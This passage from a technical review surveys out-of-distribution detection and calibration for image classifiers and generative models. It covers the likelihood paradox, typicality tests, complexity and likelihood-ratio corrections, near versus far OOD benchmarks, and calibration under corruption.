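The standard normal model almost never produces points like those OOD data, even though it gives them a far higher density. A sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so its mean is 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The OOD points have a squared distance of around 768, about 29 standard deviations below the mean. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in 3,072 dimensions the region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability, despite its high density.

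Samples fall instead in the *typical set*, where the negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy $H$. For the standard normal, this is a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers are in the same position as the points near the centre, and proposed flagging a batch of $M$ images when

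$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, and $\epsilon$ is set by resampling batches of held-out familiar images so that about 1% of the batches raise a false alarm. The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. In the normal example, each OOD point is about 1,152 nats from the entropy, while a typical sample is about 39 nats away.

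With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones. But it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that the test couldn't separate them. The test also works best when all the images in a batch come from a single source, and deployed systems seldom receive such batches.

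*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of highest density. On this view, a model can describe its training data well and still fail as a density-based detector.

### Simple images and predictable pixels

Typicality explains how a model can assign high density to images it doesn't generate, but not why images of house numbers in particular have high density. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that the likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and computed its likelihoods on 12 datasets. Constant-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by three sets of greyscale images with large black backgrounds, and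 random noise had the lowest.

They then varied complexity alone by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed file size was below $-0.9$. File size alone would therefore detect OOD images about as well as these models do.

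Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a mechanism inside the flows. Each layer of the flows they studied leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

$$y = (x + t)\cdot e^{s}$$

A small network computes $t$ and $s$ from the unchanged pixels. Larger values of $s$ raise the volume term, but they also push $y$ away from the centre of the Gaussian, unless $t$ is close to $-x$. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict the transformed pixels. In the usual design, unchanged and transformed pixels alternate in a chessboard pattern, so the network can often predict a pixel well enough by copying its neighbours. Copying works on any smooth image, including a photo of a house number.

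Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues made the copying harder by adding a narrow layer to the small network. A flow trained on FashionMNIST then gave clothing images a higher likelihood than MNIST digits. The same change narrowed the gap between CelebA and SVHN but did not quite reverse it. They also trained flows on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers had AUROCs close to 1, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.73.

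These experiments are the best evidence about what causes these high likelihoods in flows, because they changed the suspected mechanism and measured the result. They don't directly explain the same behavior in PixelCNN or variational autoencoders. Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that for any density model, there is another that gives the training images exactly the same likelihood and gives any chosen OOD images an arbitrarily high likelihood. Both models have the same training loss, so the network's design has to determine which one is learned.

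### Would a perfect density model fail too?

Under the typicality explanation, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give house numbers a high density. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that this is implausible. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density of house numbers should be zero, and a model that gives them any positive density is wrong.

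A tiny model error can make OOD images more likely than training images. Suppose there are a million equally likely training images and 100 OOD images, and a model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the training images to the OOD images. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each training image. But only one sample in 10,000 would be an OOD image, and the log-likelihood of each training image would fall by only 0.0001 nats. The error would not show up in the samples or in the likelihood of held-out images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an even simpler example, in which a single Gaussian fitted to data peaks at zero even though values near zero are very rare in the data.

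Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence is all heads, yet the typical set excludes it. If we add that sequence and remove one with 75% heads, the new set is the same size and has slightly more probability. Whether to flag the all-heads sequence therefore depends on what kind of OOD data we expect.

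They proved that some such expectation is unavoidable, since every score computed from a single image does no better than chance against some OOD distribution. For example, take points from a two-dimensional standard normal and rotate each one around the centre until it lies on a diagonal line. The points now form a line instead of a round cloud, but each keeps its original density because its distance from the centre hasn't changed. A density-based detector therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

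Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, deny that better estimation would solve the problem, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the data, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose a brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 has the density $2x$, so 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and 0.1 has a density of 0.2. If a camera records $x^3$ instead, the density becomes $2/(3x)$, which is 0.74 for the brighter value and 6.7 for the darker one. The recordings contain the same information, but the darker value now has the higher density. Typicality has the same weakness. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a change of coordinates can swap the scores of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

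Zhang and colleagues answer that a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still detect images that the training distribution never produces. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. Both points are correct, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the true density of house numbers is exactly zero, which Zhang and colleagues admit is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh have the stronger case in practice, because the density models people use assign a positive density to every image.

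In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) offer an account that fits with the idea of small errors. They assume that images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that simpler images lie near surfaces with fewer dimensions still. In their example, a model in three dimensions combines a flat sheet of familiar data with a thin thread of OOD data. If both have a spread of 1 along their long directions and 0.0001 along the others, and the thread has one thousandth of the probability, the density at the thread's centre is still about ten times that at the sheet's centre, because the thread has so little volume.

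This also explains why the effect runs only one way. A model can put a high density on a thread while using almost no probability. Putting the same density on OOD data with more dimensions than the training data would take so much probability that such images would appear among the model's samples. Kamkari and colleagues don't claim to explain why the thread coincides with real house numbers, but they point to the preference for local pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

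### Repairs

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, return to the density ratio. Images with more black pixels had higher likelihoods under their FashionMNIST model, with a correlation of 0.85. They therefore trained a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, on copies of the training data with some of the pixels (usually 10–20%) replaced at random. This destroys the objects but preserves general statistics such as the amount of background. The score is

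$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

and a low value suggests an OOD input. If both models give the background the same likelihood, it cancels. The change of coordinates cancels too, so the ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection. The AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from bacterial DNA. The familiar classes were bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD classes were bacteria discovered after 2016. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. The Mahalanobis method, which had reached 0.942 on MNIST, scored 0.525 on the DNA. In all these tests, Ren and colleagues tuned the second model on a separate set of OOD data, though they also got good results when they tuned it on simulated OOD data.

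Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the second model, which needs no training. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, and the log-likelihood is in the same unit, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A house number needs few bits under the generative model, but the compressor also stores it in few bits, so its simplicity no longer counts in its favour. The AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 were:

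| OOD dataset | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The comparison images came from the training set. CIFAR-10's test images scored 0.618 by the same measure, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably arises because the model wasn't trained on those images, rather than because they belong to new classes.

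Zhang and colleagues suggest that such repairs work because they correct a known error in the model. Kamkari and colleagues instead estimate the number of dimensions of the surface around each image, and accept the image only if both this number and the likelihood are high enough. Their method matched or beat the best earlier results for the same generative models.

Newer generative models still have this problem. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Kamkari and colleagues found that one trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihood to MNIST images than to FashionMNIST images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces the influence of image complexity to the steps with little noise and corrects for it with another likelihood ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models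 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates density in a learned representation instead of pixels, but the results depend on the noise level.

Other methods replace the likelihood with different outputs of the diffusion model. One is the score, the gradient of the log-density, which these models learn to remove noise. But *EigenScore* (2025) shows that the size of the score can also be lower on SVHN than on the training data. It instead uses the covariance of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one, on the grounds that this spread grows as inputs move away from the training distribution. *SCOPED* (2025) combines the score with the curvature of the log-density.

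Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, without changing the flow. Images less similar to a stored set of familiar ones get more noise. Familiar images then receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, even if the flow is given only noise in place of the image. In that case, the similarity comparison must be detecting the unfamiliar images, because the flow has no other information about them. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still listed the likelihood failure as a limit on the reliability of such methods.

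The failure is much less common outside images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows trained on tabular data assigned higher likelihood to familiar rows than to unfamiliar ones, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the failure is rare in such data.

### Density and epistemic uncertainty

An image's density under one model does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which depends on how much plausible models disagree about the image, whether they are classifiers predicting its label or density models estimating its density. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the model is exactly right and there is nothing left to learn about its parameters, but its AUROC is close to 0. That low score is evidence against using density as a detector, but it is not evidence about whether mutual information or any other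 epistemic estimate is accurate.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a single fitted density ignores the many other density models that fit the training data equally well. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, as Nalisnick and colleagues did in 2018, doesn't measure the disagreement between them. Choi and colleagues included this disagreement in their 2018 score, which subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across an ensemble from its mean, and reported accurate detection. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this performance in 2019, and when Ren and colleagues applied the score to FashionMNIST and MNIST with five models, its AUROC was 0.221. Disagreement between density models is at least the right kind of quantity for measuring epistemic uncertainty, but so far using it hasn't reliably fixed out-of-distribution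 detection.

Improving a density model can make it a worse OOD detector. In the one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, where the training mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2, a density model with the correct mean has an AUROC of about 0.86. If we move its mean far below zero, it fits the training data badly but assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers, so its AUROC approaches 0.92, the maximum for this example. A researcher who chose between these models by AUROC would pick the one that fits the training data worse.

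The SVHN test was still useful because it showed that a model with good held-out likelihoods and realistic samples could be a bad detector. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a detector works. With the complexity correction, a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929, but CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.535.

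## What is the difference between near and far shift, and what does each test?

Many benchmarks now distinguish *near OOD* inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from *far OOD* inputs, which plainly differ from it. The PixelCNN++ detector illustrates the difference, as it scored 0.929 on SVHN (far) but only 0.535 on CIFAR-100 (near). In a medical example from *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) describe a patient with an unusual combination of diseases as near OOD and the output of a completely broken sensor as far OOD. They argue that near inputs are more common in practice.

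The two terms mix two scales. One is how similar the images look, and the other is whether their classes are new. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the inputs depict, such as classes absent from training. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a camera produces blurred photographs of the same animals. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, three common test sets compare as follows:

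| Test set | Appearance | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar small photographs | New |
| SVHN | Close-ups of house numbers | New |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Slightly to severely altered | Same |

A heavily blurred photo of a cat may look less like the CIFAR-10 training images than any CIFAR-100 photo does, but its correct label is still "cat". Such an image could be called "far" in appearance but not in class. New classes also vary in how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100's pickup trucks resemble CIFAR-10's truck class, while its oranges don't resemble any CIFAR-10 class.

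### Measuring nearness

Winkens and colleagues tried to replace the loose labels with a number, the *confusion log probability*. They train five classifiers on both datasets together, with the classes of both as possible answers. They then run the classifiers on held-out OOD images and add up the probability that goes to the in-distribution classes. If $c_k(x)$ is the classifiers' average probability for class $k$, and $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of in-distribution classes, then

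$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

where $D_{\text{test}}$ contains the held-out OOD images. Values close to zero indicate near OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, CIFAR-100's leopards have a value of −1.93, so with natural logarithms the classifiers gave CIFAR-10's classes 14.5% of the probability on average. For oak trees, the value is −5.34, or 0.5%.

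The next table shows the range of values across the OOD classes and the AUROC of three detectors. The third detector uses contrastive training, which counteracts feature collapse by pushing apart the features of different images, even those in the same class.

| Training set and OOD set | Confusion log probability | Top class probability | Mahalanobis | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
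| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

Researchers often treat CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a near test, but its difficulty varies widely. Its single AUROC averages over classes close to CIFAR-10's, such as leopards, and distant ones, such as oranges. Detection without contrastive training was worse than chance on classes very similar to the training classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 also did worse on nearer images. The AUROC of their predictive entropy was 0.966 on SVHN, 0.918 on CIFAR-100 and 0.865 on near-OOD images made for the evaluation.

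The confusion log probability measures only how easily classifiers confuse the classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10, every class is an in-distribution class, so all the probability goes to $C_{\text{in}}$ and the value is $\log 1 = 0$, however severe the corruption.

The classifiers used to compute this measure have already trained on labelled examples of the new classes, so a high value means that confusion remains even with those examples. If nobody could tell a pickup truck from a truck in a 32-by-32-pixel image, the uncertainty about which one it shows is aleatoric. The nearest OOD images may therefore be a poor test of epistemic uncertainty. In the experiments by Winkens and colleagues, networks with and without contrastive training both ranked one pickup truck among the most familiar images and matched it to the truck class. This is a detection error, although "truck" is a reasonable label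 for a pickup truck.

### When pretraining has covered the unknown classes

Large pretrained networks made one of these near tests much easier. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with thousands of classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. Their best transformer reached 0.96 with the Mahalanobis method and 0.92 with the top class probability.

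A convolutional network with the same pretraining reached only 0.82, so pretraining alone doesn't explain this. Labels also helped, since a transformer pretrained without them reached 0.89, while one pretrained with them reached 0.93 at about the same CIFAR-100 accuracy. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96, though their task was easier because they had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes instead of CIFAR-100's hundred.

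Near detection is still hard on other datasets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images that the makers of ImageNet had mislabelled and that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, under the label "electric ray". When detectors accepted 95% of the in-distribution images, every combination of network and detector also accepted at least 51% of these. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the lowest rate was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a large pretrained network. The images are difficult partly because of how they were selected, since each had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels.

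The transformers that Fort and colleagues tested were probably already familiar with the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, because they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes dogs, ships and aeroplanes. They may have detected a ship because they could recognise it as something outside CIFAR-100's classes. In that case, the high AUROC comes from knowledge about ships.

Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features, using a few labelled images from the unknown classes. One image per class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. By definition, suitable further data reduce epistemic uncertainty. But here, more images of ships made ships easier to flag, because the score measured whether an image belonged to the original classes.

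Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of coverage more directly in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a last layer on CIFAR-10, and used held-out ImageNet photographs as the OOD set. They don't count CIFAR images as covered by the pretraining, because CIFAR's low-resolution pictures look so different from ImageNet's.

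The result depended on the pretraining method. A network pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 0.958, while MoCo v2, pretrained without them, had 0.694. Yet both were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their AUROCs on low-resolution scenes were close, at 0.903 and 0.876. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and captions from the web, scored only 0.611 on the ImageNet photographs. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels gathers each class into a tight cluster, away from the new classifier's regions, while pretraining without labels scatters the images so that some fall inside those regions. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure the regions.

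The features still contained the information needed for detection, since a nearest-neighbour detector applied to the frozen features reached an AUROC of almost 1.00 for every network. Image quality may explain some of this success, because the CIFAR images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels and the ImageNet photographs were not. When the training set was Caltech-101, whose photographs have ordinary resolution, the nearest-neighbour AUROCs were lower, between 0.962 and 0.986.

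### Known objects in the unknown set

A near test needs OOD images that resemble the training set, which makes it easy to include training classes by mistake. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD sets, ignoring unclear cases, and counted those that contained an object from any ImageNet class:

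| OOD set | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy and hard versions | 53.4% and 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the category is new but the picture contains a known object, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

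This contamination can penalise the better network. One photograph of a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, also shows oranges, which are. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an unfamiliar image.

To estimate the size of the distortion, suppose a detector is perfect, but a share $p$ of the OOD images contain known objects and receive the same scores as ordinary in-distribution images. Comparisons with those images are no better than chance, so the AUROC is $(1-p) + p/2$. For Places, this gives 0.70.

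When Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a real transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered its false positive rate by 33.2 percentage points with the Mahalanobis method and 25.6 with the top class probability, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the methods. They then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves.

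Careful checking doesn't always settle what an image shows. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. That project had marked 474 of them as definitely outside the 1,000 classes and the rest as uncertain. Even among the 474, the new annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197 and could not decide on another 72.

### New classes or a new style?

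Even a clean OOD set may differ from the training set in style as well as in class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tries to separate the two by using 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21k, which were collected in the same way as the images of the 1,000 training classes. It excludes ambiguous classes and all living organisms, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. Some known objects may remain, because the final check for mislabelled images took six hours, less than a second per image.

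They compared nine detectors across 13 convolutional networks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

ViM combines features with logits, and ASH-B edits the activations of a late layer. Both clearly beat the top class probability on OpenImage-O, but not on ImageNet-OOD, whose images match the training set in style. In the last column, a detector should give photographs of new classes higher scores than sketches of known ones. All the AUROCs in that column are below 0.5, so the detectors flag the sketches more readily.

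Yang and colleagues also compared new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles. They used a separate network to find images from both sets that were equally far from the training images. Three newer detectors still responded more to the change of style than to the new classes. In one example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that one detector, ReAct, rated as less familiar than the ostrich fell from over 99% to 61%.

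A control experiment used untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so every image should be equally unfamiliar and the AUROC should be 0.5. Instead, detectors flagged blurred images and rated noisy ones as familiar. The scores therefore depended partly on image properties unrelated to training. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC stayed near 0.5, which suggests that the dataset's makers had removed most such cues.

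None of the nine detectors uses mutual information, so the study doesn't show how ensemble disagreement would respond. A strong response to sketches also isn't necessarily a fault in an uncertainty estimate. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) found that a standard ImageNet network classified only 24.1% of such sketches correctly, so high uncertainty about them would be justified.

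### Should a detector flag an image that the model gets right?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject images with covariate shift. Some benchmarks count every shifted image as OOD, while others count shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. Averly and Chao propose that the answer should depend on the model: the detector should accept an image if the classifier $f$ predicts its correct label $y$, and reject it if $f(x) \neq y$. Under this rule, the detector should reject all images of new classes, because the classifier can't label them correctly, as well as ordinary test images that the classifier gets wrong.

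Their comparison of two networks on ImageNet-R shows why rejecting everything is a bad target. The standard network classified 36.2% of the images correctly, and a CLIP network classified 60.6% correctly. With a threshold on the top class probability that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the standard network accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R and CLIP accepted 92.3%. If every shifted image should be rejected, CLIP looks like the worse detector because it is more confident on these images, even though it classifies more of them correctly. But accepting everything is also risky. Even if the standard network accepted every image it classified correctly, at least 35.4% of the images were both accepted and misclassified.

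In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that safety monitors should look for errors instead of OOD inputs. They call this *out-of-model-scope* detection. One of their reasons is that covariate shift has no natural boundary, so the point at which images become "OOD" is a matter of choice. When they brightened CIFAR-10's test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%.

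They also point out that even a perfect OOD detector would miss errors. A test set could combine 10,000 original images with the same images at the second level of brightening, where accuracy is 55.2%. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images, including 5,520 that the network classified correctly, and accept all the originals, including 630 that the network got wrong. It would therefore catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%. In tests by Guérin and colleagues with new classes, where every OOD prediction is wrong, a perfect detector still missed more than 7% of errors in most cases. In both cases, adding more OOD images would make the missed errors a smaller share of the total.

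Changing the target from new classes to errors can reverse the ranking of two detection methods. In Yang and colleagues' tests with ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit was slightly better than the top class probability at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at detecting errors (0.841 against 0.869). Its small advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet images as more familiar, not from giving the new classes lower scores. This helps when every ImageNet image counts as in-distribution but hurts when the aim is to catch errors.

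Guérin and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is a safety monitor, and later work has adopted their distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers vision-based landing, treats out-of-model-scope monitoring as a refinement of OOD monitoring. New classes matter in themselves for other purposes, such as extending a classifier. A developer doing that needs to find objects the classifier has no label for, and would gain little from blurred images of classes it already has.

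But errors aren't a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty either. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous images, and more data would not prevent them, yet an error monitor should catch them. The target also depends on which images the classifier gets wrong, so the test differs between two networks even when the images are the same.

### Claims that near and far tests can support

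A far test can support the claim that an uncertainty estimate rises when the input is grossly abnormal, which is useful for catching a failed camera. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors, including some that did well on natural photographs, struggled with simple synthetic images. The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 images in both style and class, so a high AUROC on SVHN doesn't show that the estimate responds to the difference in class.

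A near test can support that claim if the new images match the training set in style, as in ImageNet-OOD or Ahmed and Courville's tests, which held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time. The evidence is stronger if the same score stays near 0.5 on an untrained network. For a pretrained network, success supports only the narrower claim that the score can separate the chosen classes from others, some of which the network may have learned well in pretraining.

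A bad result on a near test is harder to interpret. Low uncertainty about a pickup truck may be reasonable if "truck" is the closest available label. To find out whether the uncertainty is epistemic, researchers could add labelled pickup trucks to the training set, retrain the network, and check whether its uncertainty about new pickup trucks falls.

Neither near-shift nor far-shift tests can show whether the size of an uncertainty estimate is right, because images of leopards or house numbers have no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten classes. Researchers can test this with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which keep their correct labels, by checking whether a network's confidence falls as far as its accuracy does.

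## Do uncertainty estimates stay calibrated when the data shifts?

Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 95% average confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images, and blurring the images lowers its accuracy to 60%. An OOD benchmark would only test whether the network is more uncertain on the blurred images, while a calibration test checks whether its average confidence falls to about 60%. The calibration test is possible because blurring doesn't change the images' correct labels.

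### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

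If a bin holds 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct, its gap is 0.20. In a test set of 1,000 predictions, that bin adds 0.02 to the ECE.

Two other measures need no bins. The *negative log-likelihood* is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The *Brier score* is the average of $\sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$, where $o_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both are proper scoring rules, so on average they are lowest for the true probabilities. With two classes and natural logarithms, the 100 predictions in the example would score as follows at two levels of confidence:

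| Stated confidence | Gap in the bin | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They applied 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also rotated and translated MNIST digits, tested text classifiers, and tested a model that predicts ad clicks by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

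They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights. Some versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They also tested *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one constant $T$, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) had found it surprisingly effective on most datasets in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 between the logits gives a confidence of 90%, and dividing by $T = 2.6$ reduces this to 70% without changing the predicted class.

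Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
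| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still improved calibration on corrupted ones, but its calibration error grew quickly and ended up well above the ensemble's. On the advert data, it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network did not give the same benefit, although Abe and colleagues later found larger single networks that matched ensembles. But on MNIST, variational inference had the best Brier score under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on clean digits. On the adverts, the ensemble's median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's, and dropout had the better Brier score once more than 60% of feature values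 were random.

The evidence favours ensembles more than it favours epistemic methods as a class. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods which take epistemic uncertainty into account clearly beat temperature scaling as the shift grows, plausibly because averaging networks that extrapolate differently lowers confidence. But the last-layer methods also represent epistemic uncertainty, and on CIFAR-10 they were slightly worse calibrated than the ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues also found that a close approximation to the posterior, obtained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, lost accuracy on corrupted images, which is further evidence against a general rule that epistemic methods do better under shift.

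### Later networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration still got worse with corruption, but more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images and better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The amount of pretraining data had little effect on calibration on clean images. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images.

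In the 2021 study, the network families with the best calibration on ImageNet also tended to have the best calibration on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019 that good calibration on familiar data doesn't usually carry over to shifted data. The two results are compatible because the 2019 study compared methods applied to the same network design, while the 2021 study compared designs. More recent evidence supports the 2019 finding for methods. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar medical images and again on images from other sources. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive.

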